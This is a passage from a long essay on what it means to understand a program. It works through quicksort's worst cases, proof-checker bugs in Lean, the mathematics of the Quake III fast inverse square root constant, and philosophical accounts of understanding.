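Knowing the full mapping is also not sufficient for understanding a program. The three programs for the greatest common divisor already suggested this, and a lookup table shows it more clearly. If a program only has to handle numbers from 1 to 100, its author could store all 10,000 answers and have the program look them up. It would agree with Euclid's program on every pair in that range. But the reason Euclid's program returns 3 for 24 and 15 has to do with their common divisors, while the lookup program returns 3 because that is the stored entry. The two programs also go wrong differently, since a typing error in one stored entry affects only that pair, while swapping two lines in Euclid's program gives wrong results for many.

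Quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order, has a less obvious feature that does not appear in its mapping. It chooses one item as the "pivot", divides the other items into those that are smaller and those that are not, and sorts each group in the same way. This version uses the first item as the pivot:

```
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot = items[0]
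    smaller = []
    larger = []
    for x in items[1:]:
        if x < pivot:
            smaller.append(x)
        else:
            larger.append(x)
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

Given 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, a quicksort that uses the first number as the pivot compares the other four numbers with 5 and gets the groups (2, 1) and (8, 9). Each group takes one more comparison, for a total of six. But if the same numbers are already in order, it makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons. The first pivot is 1, so the other four numbers all go into the larger group. The next pivot is 2, so the remaining three go into the larger group, and so on.

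The difference grows quickly with the length of the list:

| Items | Comparisons if already sorted | Average comparisons if shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 24 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 648 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,986 |

The figures for sorted lists are sums like 999 + 998 + … + 1. For n different items in random order, the average number of comparisons is 2(n + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) − 4n. This average is much lower because the program compares two items only if one becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them. For the smallest and largest of 1,000 items, the chance of this is 2 in 1,000.

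In an online forum, someone who had interviewed many software developers guessed that fewer than 5% really understand quicksort, if that includes knowing how slow it can be on bad lists. Another participant replied that the rest had probably never tried. The participant thought it was easy to see that quicksort keeps the list's length and items, and was fairly sure that an hour would be enough to work out the bad cases from the algorithm alone, explain them, and change the algorithm to handle one of them well, but conceded that it might take longer and that this would be an interesting experiment.

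The 5% is one person's guess, and the reply is a prediction that neither of them tested. But the derivation is short. Each call compares the pivot with every other item, so the total depends on how fast the groups shrink. They shrink slowest when the pivot is the smallest or largest item, and in a sorted list the first item is always the smallest. Choosing the pivot at random prevents sorted lists with no repeated items from being especially slow, without changing any result. If understanding includes what a person can work out when asked, more than 5% of developers may understand quicksort. Still, they have to realise that speed is worth asking about, and knowing that the program sorts every list correctly doesn't help them realise it.

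### Proofs that explain and proofs that only convince

The proof for Euclid's program explains why it works. Other proofs establish a result without doing so, as one can see with a program of a single instruction:

```
def g(n):
    return (n * n * n - n) % 6
```

The program returns 0 for every whole number n. One proof checks six cases, which are enough because the output depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 6. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, n³ − n is 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. The proof is complete, but it makes the result look like a series of coincidences.

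The other proof rewrites n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three neighbouring numbers. One of them must be a multiple of 3, and at least one must be even, so the product is a multiple of 6. Someone who knows this can also predict what happens if the 6 is changed to 24, which they couldn't do from the six cases alone. The program will still return 0 for every odd n, because n − 1 and n + 1 are then both even and one of them is a multiple of 4.

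A solver is a program that checks cases on a much larger scale. It takes a claim written as a formula and looks for values that would make it false, ruling out many combinations at once. If it finds none, the claim holds, but the record of its search can be extremely long. A solver could also find exceptions that the argument about neighbouring numbers does not reveal. For example, the claim about `g` is false on a machine that keeps only the last 32 bits of each result. The cube of 1,626 is 4,298,942,376, which is too large for 32 bits, so the machine keeps 3,975,080 instead. It then subtracts 1,626 and gets a number that leaves remainder 2.

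Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about what kind of proof verification provides. In 1969 Tony Hoare called programming an exact science, in which people could prove programs correct as they prove theorems. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis disagreed in a 1979 article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that good mathematical proofs are usually elegant enough for an expert to see why the conclusion follows, while proofs about programs are long, hard to grasp and do not explain why their conclusions hold. They also stressed that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it in other work, which hardly anyone will do for a tedious proof about one program.

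The proof for Euclid's program shows that this is not true of all proofs about programs. But Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to prove their work correct, had already noticed the problem. After a long proof about a two-line loop that finds the first suitable item in a sequence, he admits that "the pomp and length of the above proof infuriate me as well". He proposes naming such a result, in this case the "Linear Search Theorem", and reusing it, as mathematicians do with their theorems. He also advises programmers to write simple programs so that the proofs stay manageable. On this view, whether a proof can explain a program depends partly on how the program is written.

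Another objection was that verifying large programs was too much work, and Hoare admitted in 1981 that it was hardly achievable in practice. That objection has become weaker. According to Lean's slides of June 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote the data compression library zlib in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The AI also proved that, for any data within a size limit, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original.

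People can benefit from this proof without understanding it, but the theorem leaves out much of what someone might want to know about zlib. For example, a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues observe in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that proofs in mathematics have also become so sophisticated that they stretch the limits of human comprehension.

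### Trusting the checker and the machine

When a proof is too long for people to read, they have to trust the program that checks it. That program might contain mistakes, and so might a program that checks the checker. Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord replied in 2007 that a proof checker can be relatively small, which usually makes it easier to verify than the programs it is used on.

An incident in July 2026 tested this reply. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts how Ramana Kumar published a refutation of the Collatz conjecture that had passed both Lean's checker and an independent one, Nanoda. But the refutation was wrong. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part that users have to trust. According to Lean's release note of July 2026, Nanoda did not have the same bug, but a proof can exploit unrelated bugs in both checkers at once, as Kumar's did.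 In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying they issued a fix within an hour of the report.

Later that year, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another nonsensical proof that Lean accepted. This time the mistake was in a function for cutting up text, not in the kernel. Both false proofs exploited a specific bug, so they don't suggest that ordinary checked proofs are often wrong. They do show that even a small checker can have bugs, and that bugs outside the checker can also let a false proof through.

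Some philosophers conclude that what we learn from a checker is empirical knowledge, like the result of an experiment, because a physical machine did the checking. Tyler Burge disagrees. People need experience of red to know that red is a colour, but their justification for believing it does not depend on experience, and Burge holds that the same is true of proofs by computer. The Collatz incident is awkward for this view, because a discovery about a particular piece of software gave people their reason to reject the refutation.

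The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection to verification in 1988. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people have to test a physical machine to find out whether it will carry out the program correctly. Dijkstra had partly answered this objection in 1970 by saying that a proof should state what it requires of the machine. The proof of the remainder program, for example, requires exact arithmetic for whole numbers up to twice the number being divided. If the machine meets the requirements, the result will be right, but Fetzer's point is that no proof about the program can establish that the machine meets them.

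People can extend proofs to the compiler and hardware that a program relies on. In the 1980s, researchers at the company Computational Logic produced machine-checked proofs about applications, compilers, an assembler, and a microprocessor down to its logic gates. Such proofs leave less to take on trust, but a chip can still have a manufacturing defect. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, uses a choice between aircraft to question whether verification is the ideal and testing merely a necessary evil. Few people would want to be the first to fly in an aircraft just because someone had proved its software correct. Knuth once warned readers about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". *Complementary validation* (2008), which quotes this, recommends considering how probable mistakes are instead of whether they are possible, since both tests and proofs can make them less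 likely.

One can prove that the quicksort program above sorts every list, because each item goes into the correct group and the groups keep getting smaller. But in Python, the program stops with an error when given a list of 2,000 different numbers that are already in order. Each call waits for another call on a list one item shorter, and Python normally allows only about a thousand nested calls. A reader could understand the proof and every line of the program without knowing about this limit.

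## What does an explanation add once the code and all its results are known?

Someone who can trace a program and has tested it on every input may still not know why it works. In *Fast Inverse Square Root* (2003), Chris Lomont examines a few lines of code found on a programming forum. Lomont could follow each line and measured the error over all floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part, but still asked why the code works.

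### A few lines from a video game

The code appears in Quake III Arena, a game released in 1999. Given a number x, it returns approximately 1/√x, the inverse square root, which games need constantly for calculating how light falls on surfaces. In the programming language C it looks like this:

```
float InvSqrt(float x) {
    float xhalf = 0.5f * x;
    int i = *(int*)&x;
    i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
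    x = *(float*)&i;
    x = x * (1.5f - xhalf * x * x);
    return x;
}
```

The computer stores x as 32 bits. The line that begins with `int i` takes those bits and reads them as if they were a whole number. Then `i >> 1` removes the last bit, which halves i and drops any fraction, and the program subtracts the half from `0x5f3759df`, which is 1,597,463,007 written in base 16. It reads the bits of the difference as a floating-point number again, and this is its first guess. The last calculation improves the guess. For x = 16 the trace is:

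| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Bits of 16, read as a whole number | 1,098,907,648 |
| Half of that | 549,453,824 |
| 1,597,463,007 minus the half | 1,048,009,183 |
| Those bits, read as a floating-point number | 0.24155 |
| After the last calculation | 0.24958 |

The right answer is 0.25, so the guess is 3.4% too low and the final result 0.17% too low. In Lomont's tests the result was never off by more than 0.1752%, and the code ran about four times as fast as the ordinary calculation. The trace doesn't show what subtracting from 1,597,463,007 has to do with square roots. The programmers of Quake III don't seem to have known, since their only comment on that line expresses confusion.

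### Reading the bits as a logarithm

The explanation starts with how the computer stores a number. It writes a positive number as (1 + m) × 2^e, where e is a whole number and m is at least 0 and less than 1. For example, 16 is (1 + 0) × 2⁴ and 24 is (1 + 0.5) × 2⁴. The first bit holds the sign, the next eight hold e + 127, and the last 23 hold m. Reading all the bits as one whole number therefore gives 2²³ × (e + 127 + m). For 16 this is 2²³ × 131, the first number in the trace.

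The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get it. For (1 + m) × 2^e, it is e plus the logarithm of 1 + m. The logarithm of 1 + m equals m when m is 0 or 1 and differs from m by at most 0.086 in between, so e + m is roughly the logarithm of the number. For 24, e + m is 4.5 and the true logarithm is 4.585. The whole number that the program calls i is therefore an approximate logarithm of x, apart from the factor 2²³ and the added 127. Day (2023), in *Generalising the Fast Reciprocal Square Root Algorithm*, credits this observation to a 1997 article by Jim Blinn on tricks with floating-point numbers.

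Logarithms turn powers into multiplication. Since 1/√x is x to the power −½, its logarithm is −½ times the logarithm of x. The program therefore only has to halve i and change the sign, and the constant corrects for the 127 added to the logarithm. Measured in units of 2²³, the constant should be 127 + 127/2 = 190.5. For x = 16, the calculation is 190.5 − 65.5 = 125, which stands for a logarithm of 125 − 127 = −2, and 2⁻² is 0.25, exactly 1/√16.

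The constant in Quake III is about 190.432, slightly lower than 190.5, because e + m is never more than the true logarithm and is usually a little less. This raises the guess twice. The program first subtracts too little, and then, when it converts the result back from a logarithm, it turns −0.5, for example, into 0.75 instead of 0.707. With 190.5, the guess is never too low but can be 8.9% too high. Lowering the constant spreads the error over both sides, which makes the guess worse for some numbers, including 16.

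The last calculation is a step of Newton's method, a standard way of improving a guess. It multiplies the guess y by 1.5 − 0.5 × x × y². If y is exactly right, x × y² is 1, so the factor is 1 and the step changes nothing. If y is a little too low, the factor is more than 1 and the step raises y. When x is 16, the factor is 1.033.

A plausible explanation of this code can also be wrong. David Eberly suggested that the first guess follows a straight line. Lomont later called this illuminating but incorrect, because the guess follows several straight pieces with different slopes. In *A Brief History of InvSqrt*, Robertson (2012) then found that Lomont's own analysis included a case that cannot occur with any good constant. Robertson reduced the subtraction to three cases and wrote them as a program. He confirmed by computer that the program matches the original line of code for every positive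 floating-point number, an exhaustive test that could check his explanation but could not have supplied it.

### A better guess and a worse result

If the explanation is right, one should be able to work out which constant gives the best first guess. Lomont wrote formulas for the error of the first guess with any constant, and remarked that "at this point we thoroughly understand what is happening". According to the formulas, the best constant is `0x5f37642f`, with a largest error of 3.42128%. A test over all floating-point numbers gave the same largest error. For the original constant, the formulas gave 3.43758% and the test gave 3.43756%.

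When Lomont then added the Newton step, the new constant had a larger maximum error (0.1776%) than the old one (0.1752%), even though its first guess was better. Lomont tried values on both sides of the old constant and found that `0x5f375a86` lowered the maximum error to 0.1751%. Lomont recommends this constant and ends the paper by asking why the best first guess doesn't give the best result after one step.

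The difference is too small for any player to have noticed. It was a puzzle only because Lomont had an explanation, which had led him to expect the errors in a different order. Someone who knew only the code and the measured errors would have seen three constants with slightly different errors and found nothing surprising. Lomont could also tell that the trouble had to be in the Newton step, because the predictions for the first guess had been correct almost to the last digit.

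### Why overestimates cost more

A few lines of algebra solve the puzzle:

1. Write the guess as y = (1 + d)/√x, where d is its relative error. A guess that is 10% too high has d = 0.1, and one that is 10% too low has d = −0.1.
2. Then x × y² = (1 + d)².
3. The Newton step multiplies y by 1.5 − 0.5 × (1 + d)², which is 1 − d − d²/2.
4. Multiplying this by 1 + d gives 1 − (3/2)d² − (1/2)d³.

So the step turns a relative error of d into −(3/2)d² − (1/2)d³. For x = 16, d is −0.0338 and the formula gives −0.0017, which is the 0.17% error in the trace.

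The first term is the same for overestimates and underestimates of the same size, and it is negative unless the guess was exact, so any inexact guess gives a result that is too low. The second term increases this error if the guess was too high and reduces it if the guess was too low. A guess that is 10% too high gives a result 1.55% too low, while a guess that is 10% too low gives a result 1.45% too low.

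Lomont chose the constant that makes the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate equal. This is best for the first guess but not for the step that follows. The next table gives both errors for each constant, calculated with Robertson's formulas for the first guess and then the formula for the step.

| Constant | Largest underestimate | Largest overestimate | Underestimate after the step | Overestimate after the step | Lomont's measurement |
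|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0x5f3759df` (original) | 3.438% | 3.396% | 0.1752% | 0.1750% | 0.1752% |
| `0x5f37642f` (best guess) | 3.421% | 3.421% | 0.1736% | 0.1776% | 0.1776% |
| `0x5f375a86` (best result) | 3.437% | 3.398% | 0.1751% | 0.1751% | 0.1751% |

In each row, Lomont measured the larger of the two errors after the step. The best constant makes those two errors equal. For that, the first guess has to be biased slightly low, so that the two errors before the step differ by about d²/3, or 0.039 percentage points, according to the formula. In the last row they are 3.437% and 3.398%, which differ by that amount.

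Robertson gave this solution in an undergraduate thesis and derived `0x5f375a86` from an equation, without a search. *Fast calculation of inverse square root with the use of magic constant* (Moroz, Walczyk and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller analysis. It includes the formula for the error after the step and derives both of Lomont's constants, one as the best for the guess and the other as the best after one or two steps.

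The same formula also applies to a second step. All errors are negative when that step begins, and among negative errors of this size, a larger one stays larger. The constants must therefore rank in the same order after two steps as after one, apart from effects of rounding. Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3* reports that Lomont's first constant did better than the original after two steps. A reader who knows the formula would suspect a mistake, and Lomont's table confirms it, listing an error of 0.000478% for his constant and 0.000466% for the original.

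None of this explains how anyone arrived at `0x5f3759df`. According to Day, an investigation by Rys Sommefeldt traced the code to Greg Walsh and Cleve Moler, who had learned the technique from an unpublished 1986 paper. The origin of the number itself is still unclear, according to Scientific American, and Moroz and colleagues say that it was a guess. If so, it was a good guess, only 167 below the best constant for the final result and 2,640 below the best one for the estimate before the Newton step. This suggests that whoever chose it was looking at the results after the Newton step. How the number was chosen is a question about the program's history, and one can understand why the code works without answering it.

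### What happens if something changes

An explanation also lets us predict what would happen if someone changed the program. Since the results are always too low, pushing them all up slightly reduces the largest error. *Improving the accuracy of the fast inverse square root algorithm* (Walczyk, Moroz and Cieśliński, 2018) does this by replacing 1.5 with 1.5008789 and adjusting the constant to match. This halves the largest error, to 0.088%, with the same number of operations. Someone with only a complete table of results could have noticed that they were all too low and tried the same change, but would not have known that the Newton step makes the results too low for every other constant too.

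Day allowed all the numbers in the step to vary and worked out the best combination. The constant for the first guess then becomes `0x5f200000`, which is exactly 190.25 in units of 2²³. For x = 16 the first guess is 0.21875, which is 12.5% too low and much worse than before. But with this constant every first guess is between about 8% and 13% too low, and a step designed for errors in that range can correct them very well. Day's step multiplies the guess by 1.68191 − 0.70395 × x × y², which gives 0.25002 for x = 16. The largest error is about 0.065%, a little over a third of the original. Programmers had already come close to this accuracy by searching for good combinations of numbers. The exact digits of the original constant matter only if the step keeps its original 1.5 and 0.5.

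The explanation also lets us predict which inputs give the largest errors. Multiplying x by 4 adds 2 to e, so halving i and subtracting lowers the exponent of the guess by 1. This exactly halves the guess. The true answer also halves, so the relative error stays the same and the errors repeat with every factor of 4. According to the formulas of Moroz and colleagues, the original constant gives its largest underestimate near x = 3.73 and its largest overestimate near x = 2.58, and again near 4 times those values, 16 times, and so on. We can therefore find the largest error by testing the 16.8 million floating-point numbers from 1 up to 4 instead of all 2.1 billion, apart from some rounding effects at the edge of the range.

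The repetition stops where numbers become so small, below about 10⁻³⁸, that the computer stores them differently, without the leading 1 in 1 + m. Their bits are no longer an approximate logarithm, so someone who understands the code would expect it to fail there, and it does. The smallest positive floating-point number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, whose bits read as a whole number are 1. Halving 1 and dropping the fraction gives 0, so the first guess is the constant read as a floating-point number, and the final result is about 1,350 times too small. Lomont gives the limit of 0.1752% for all floating-point numbers, but it can hold only for numbers in the normal format, as Robertson specifies. Testing the tiny numbers would also have shown this failure, but the explanation gives a tester a reason to try them.

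### From 32 bits to 64 and 8

Many programs store numbers in 64 bits, with 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for m, and use 1,023 in place of 127. The right constant for these numbers can't be read from the table of 32-bit results. Trying out constants also takes much longer. Testing a single constant on only the numbers from 1 up to 4 would take more than three months at a billion runs a second.

With the explanation, one can find a 64-bit constant by repeating the calculation with the new format's numbers. Lomont did this and got `0x5fe6ec85e7de30da`. A quick test gave the same errors as the corresponding 32-bit constant, 3.421% for the guess and 0.1776% after the Newton step. The new constant also had the same flaw, since it was chosen to be best for the guess rather than for the final result. Robertson knew how the Newton step affects overestimates and derived `0x5fe6eb50c7b537a9` instead,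 which has a largest error of 0.1751% after the step.

*Possible Reforms of the Tibetan Lunisolar Calendar* (2026) still uses Robertson's constant, so that different computers can reproduce the same calendar without an outside square-root function. The paper gives the error of the first guess as about 3.2%, but the largest error is 3.44%. This is the same as with 32 bits, because the fractional part of the constant is the same in both formats.

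Numbers with only 8 bits are at the other extreme, and their calculations can be done by hand. *On Approximate 8-bit Floating-Point Operations Using Integer Operations* (2024) gives rules for two such formats. One uses 4 bits for the exponent and 3 for m, so the bits, read as a whole number, equal 8 × (e + 7 + m). For 16, this is 88. The rule for the inverse square root is to subtract half of this number from 84. This constant is 8 × 10.5, just as the 32-bit constant was roughly 2²³ × 190.5. For 16, the result is 84 − 44 = 40, which is 8 × (−2 + 7), so the answer is 2⁻², or 0.25. For 3, the rule gives 0.625, although the true value is 0.577.

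The method also works for powers other than −½. To get an ordinary square root, one adds half of the number to 28 instead of subtracting it from 84. For 16, which is represented by 88, this gives 28 + 44 = 72, which stands for 4. Day extends the method to every fractional power, such as the inverse cube root. *Not-Quite-Transcendental Functions For Logarithmic Interpolation of Tabulated Data* (2025) uses the bits as an approximate logarithm to estimate values between the entries of a table.

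### Only a shorter description of the same facts?

One could object that the code already determines all of this, so mentioning logarithms only describes in fewer words what a complete table of results would show.

But the code describes the table more briefly than the explanation does. It also reproduces all 2.1 billion results exactly, whereas someone who knows only that the bits approximate a logarithm can work out the first guess only roughly. If explaining the results meant describing them as briefly as possible, the code itself would have been an excellent explanation, and Lomont would have had no reason to ask why it works after reading it in the forum post.

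The explanation also applies beyond the one program in the table, which has one constant and one format. Lomont's formulas work for every constant, including those nobody had tried, and with small changes they work for formats that the original programmers weren't thinking about. The formula for the Newton step doesn't depend on the format or on where the guess came from.

The objector could reply with a bigger table that contains the results for every possible constant. This is realistic for the 8-bit format, which has 256 possible constants and fewer than 128 positive numbers. The table would have fewer than 33,000 entries, and a computer could quickly fill it in and pick out the best constant. Someone who made such tables for several formats might even notice that the best constant is always close to one and a half times the bits of the number 1. That rule would be useful, but they would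 have no reason to expect it to hold for the next format, and no way to tell whether an exception was a mistake in the table or a limit of the rule.

The objection is partly right. A patient enough person could get every result in the explanation by running some program on some input, and the explanation can still be called a compressed description, though of a whole family of programs rather than of one program's results. But the person would have to know which programs to write. Lomont's search for a better constant was short because he already knew from the formulas that any good constant must lie close to the ones he had. Without the formulas, there would have been more than four billion constants to try.

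## Which account of understanding fits programs, and how can it be tested?

Lomont needed only a few facts about logarithms to work out how the inverse square root program would behave with constants that nobody had tried. Philosophers disagree about which part of such an achievement is the understanding. It could be being able to manipulate a mental picture of the program, getting many results from a few facts, knowing what depends on what, or having a correct explanation.

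Euclid's method and a lookup table are good test cases for these four accounts because they can give the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose, as before, that the lookup program stores the greatest common divisor of each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 1 to 100.

### Manipulating a representation

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2013) proposed in *Understanding as representation manipulability* that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulations only have to be mental, and what counts as useful depends on the context.

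Someone who understands Euclid's method can run it in their head on a new pair, and can also run it backwards. If m is 6 and n is 3 in one round, and the quotient in the round before was 1, then m was 9 and n was 6 in the round before. Someone who has memorised the lookup table can manipulate it too. They can find the pairs that give 50, (50, 50), (50, 100) and (100, 50), and they know that changing one entry would change the result for one pair. There isn't much else to do with a lookup program, so on this account they understand it well. But they can't say what 102 and 68 give, so they don't understand much about greatest common divisors.

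The best argument for the account is that it fits how we decide who understands something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we think a mechanic understands engines if they can make sense of one they have never seen before.

A program's text, though, is already a representation, and anyone who can trace the program can manipulate it. Suppose Tychonievich's pupil changes `3 * n + 1` to `3 * n - 1` in the Collatz program. Starting from 5, the pupil gets 14, 7, 20, 10 and 5 again, so the program never stops. The pupil has correctly answered a question about a changed program, but has no idea why this version can run forever when nobody has ever seen the original do so. To deny that the pupil understands the program, a defender of the account has to say what makes other manipulations better than tracing.

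Wilkenfeld later raised two other objections in *Understanding as Compression*. Someone might be able to correct mistakes in a proof only because they had memorised a procedure for doing so that was more complicated than the proof. And a logician might understand a proof without being able to adapt it to any other system of logic.

### Getting many results from a short description

Wilkenfeld now prefers an account that compares people. In a given context, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more information of the kind useful in that context from an accurate and shorter description. The first person must also know something about which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld measures the length of a description by adding the length of a general hypothesis about the data to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis.

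The full lookup table has 10,000 entries. Someone who notices that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter needs to remember only 5,050. If they also notice that the most common result is 1, they can remember that and 2,006 exceptions. Someone who knows Euclid's method needs no entries and can also find results for numbers above 100.

Wilkenfeld supports the account with a true story about a student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten even a fairly trivial step, he would have been lost. A logician remembers the main points and the rules of the system, and reconstructs the rest. Memorising does no harm if one can also reconstruct what one has memorised. For example, Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but could also work it out by repeated addition.

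A short program with unpredictable results is harder for this account:

```
def scramble(n):
    for i in range(3):
        n = n * n // 100 % 10000
    return n
```

Each round squares the number, drops the last two digits and keeps the next four. For 1234, 1235 and 1236, the program returns 3362, 472 and 9063. The program's text is a very short description of its results for all 10,000 numbers from 0 to 9999, so someone who has memorized it has compressed the mapping extremely well. But the text gives them hardly any idea which inputs lead to large results, or why.

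Wilkenfeld could answer that patterns in the results are also information, and that someone who could predict them would understand the program better. That seems right, but then context, rather than the amount of compression, has to determine that a pattern matters more than another thousand individual results.

The shortest description is also not always the easiest to understand. Logicians can build a system from a single connective, but it is harder to understand than a system with several. Wilkenfeld replies that the account is about what people can use, and that most people can only memorise the shorter system by rote.

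### Knowing what depends on what

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén holds that someone understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. The model need only cover the parts of the phenomenon that matter in the context. The more accurate and comprehensive it is, the better the person understands. Causation is the most familiar kind of dependence, but Dellsén allows others, such as a theorem's dependence on an axiom. The model should also show what does not depend on what.

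In Euclid's method, the result depends only on the common divisors of the two inputs, and the number of rounds depends only on the quotients. Multiplying 24 and 15 by 10 therefore changes the result from 3 to 30, but the program still takes four rounds. In the lookup program, each result depends on one entry, and no entry depends on another. Even the entries for (24, 15) and (15, 24) are independent, so someone could change one without changing the other. This model is easy to grasp, so the lookup program is easy to understand on Dellsén's account, although it doesn't explain why 24 and 15 give 3.

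Dellsén's main argument is that people can come to understand something better by learning that part of it has no explanation. Physicists describe the strength of the electromagnetic force with a constant of about 1/137, but no accepted theory explains why it has that value. If there is no explanation, physicists who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than those who were still looking for one. Similarly, a programmer who knows that a quicksort program picks its pivot at random understands the program better than one who searches the list for the reason it picked 8.

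Dellsén also points out that what we explain can differ from what we come to understand. In his model of the atom, Niels Bohr assumed that electrons move in orbits of certain fixed sizes. He used these orbits to explain the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off, but did not explain the orbits themselves. The model still improved physicists' understanding of the atom. Similarly, a programmer who learns that each call of quicksort waits for another can explain why Python stops with an error on a long sorted list, and also understands quicksort better.

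Anyone who can read a program's text can work out what each step depends on, which is a difficulty for Dellsén's account. In the Collatz program, each number depends only on the one before it. A beginner can have an accurate model of these dependencies without knowing whether the program always stops. Dellsén could say that the model is not comprehensive, because it leaves out the mathematical facts that the stopping depends on. This is a good answer, but it makes the account harder to apply, because we can't change a mathematical fact to see what depends on it, as we can with an instruction.

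### Having a correct explanation

The most traditional account, which Michael Strevens calls the "simple view", is that someone understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa similarly thinks that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation. An advantage of this view is that we need no new theory of understanding if we already know what counts as a good explanation and what counts as knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them when they test explanations and reject bad ones.

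Euclid's method works because each round leaves the common divisors unchanged and the last divisor is the greatest of them. People who grasp this explanation can usually also do what the other accounts require. The lookup program returns 3 for 24 and 15 because that is the stored entry. This fully explains what the program did, though not the author's reason for storing a 3 there.

The Collatz program is a problem for this account too. The rough explanation of why its numbers tend to come down treats the halvings as if coin tosses decided them. That assumption is false, so on a strict reading of the account the explanation can't give anyone understanding. But people who know the explanation can predict that the numbers would tend to grow if the program used `5 * n + 1` instead of `3 * n + 1`, because each odd number would typically be about five quarters of the one before. They seem to understand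 more than people who don't know the explanation.

Philosophers disagree about how inaccurate a representation can be and still provide understanding. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people can understand an opaque machine learning model through a simpler model that isn't entirely faithful to it. Páez compares such models to the idealisations that scientists use, which Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* drops the accuracy requirement altogether. In its version of the manipulation account, a person only has to be able to use the representation to satisfy the interests that matter in the context.

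Programs suggest a more limited tolerance for false assumptions. Readers of Euclid's program usually assume that whole numbers can be any size, which is false on a machine that keeps only 32 bits. The assumption does no harm, because the program never produces a number larger than its inputs. But the multiplying program doubles b in every round, so the same assumption can lead readers to miss a wrong result. To know whether a false assumption is harmless, a reader has to know which results depend on it.

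This is a reason to prefer Dellsén's account for programs, as long as the model includes the relevant mathematics. The account also gives sensible results for the lookup table and the random pivot. But it leaves open why a person can have a program's entire text in front of them and still not grasp the model. Wilkenfeld's idea of compression explains this, because the text of a large program contains far more than anyone can keep in mind.

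The choice may also depend on who is asking. Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, argues that context determines both what we should measure and how much of it is enough. He quotes Hasok Chang, who writes that simply following an algorithm gives no relevant understanding to someone who wants to visualise what is going on. But for someone who wants to derive a prediction, Chang thinks knowing how to apply the right tricks is understanding in the relevant sense.

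### Tychonievich's seven criteria

These accounts don't include a way to tell whether a person understands a particular program. In *Cognitive load theory, my first postulate, and education*, Tychonievich lists seven abilities that might be what we mean by understanding a process. He has doubts about the first four and has not been able to rule out the other three.

| Criterion | Example from Euclid's method | Tychonievich's doubt | Account it serves |
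|---|---|---|---|
| Finding inputs for a given output | (14, 21) gives 7 | Encryption makes this hard on purpose, but that isn't what he means by hard to understand | Manipulation |
| Modifying the process to do something else | Make it return the least common multiple | This only means that one can design processes | Manipulation |
| Describing it in simpler pieces, and so teaching it | Teach remainders first, then the loop | He can teach people to trace any machine code without understanding all of it | Compression |
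| Knowing the purpose of its design | It helps to reduce fractions | Some things have no purpose or design | Explanation |
| Proofs or shortcuts | 1,000,000 and 999,999 give 1, because a common divisor must also divide their difference | He can't yet define the "every step" that a shortcut avoids | Compression and explanation |
| Making true statements about classes of inputs | If n divides m, the program stops after one round | It feels too simplistic | Compression |
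| Saying what would happen without a given piece, or with a different one | Without the lines that end the loop, the program would try to divide by zero | None in particular | Dependence |

The doubt about finding inputs is justified. Someone can understand the multiplying program perfectly and still need a while to find two numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 (83 and 97).

The computer scientist Peter Naur also treated the ability to modify a program as a sign of understanding, but some changes test understanding better than others. A programmer who knows only that Euclid's program returns the greatest common divisor can make it compute the least common multiple by adding a calculation at the end, which for 24 and 15 is 24 × 15 ÷ 3 = 120. To replace the remainder in the loop with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, the programmer has to know why the loop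 would still work.

The doubt about teaching is less convincing. Someone who teaches a pupil to trace machine code has explained the machine's instructions but has not described any particular program in simpler pieces. The criterion still holds if it requires teaching the program itself.

Shortcuts are hard to define because people can count steps in different ways. Finding a remainder is a single step in one version of Euclid's program, but a shortcut past a million subtractions in another. One could define a shortcut relative to a particular program text, as a way of answering a question without carrying out all the instructions the text would require.

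The criterion only works for classes of inputs that one can recognise without running the program. Other classes can be trivial. For example, nobody needs to understand the program to say that all pairs that give 7 give 7.

The last criterion fits Dellsén's account best, but it is easy to satisfy with an uninformative statement, such as that changing 100 to 1000 in `scramble` would make the program keep different digits. This is true and concrete, but it gives little information about the results. A stricter version would require an explanation of how the change affects the results for all inputs, or for a whole class of them.

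Tychonievich also imagines someone who works through a tangled program for years without ever seeing how it operates. Eventually they start to sense which steps they can skip. Tychonievich asks whether they are starting to understand the program, and leaves the question open. If their instincts are reliable, the answer is probably yes on the manipulation account, but no on the view that understanding requires an explanation.

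### A five-level scale

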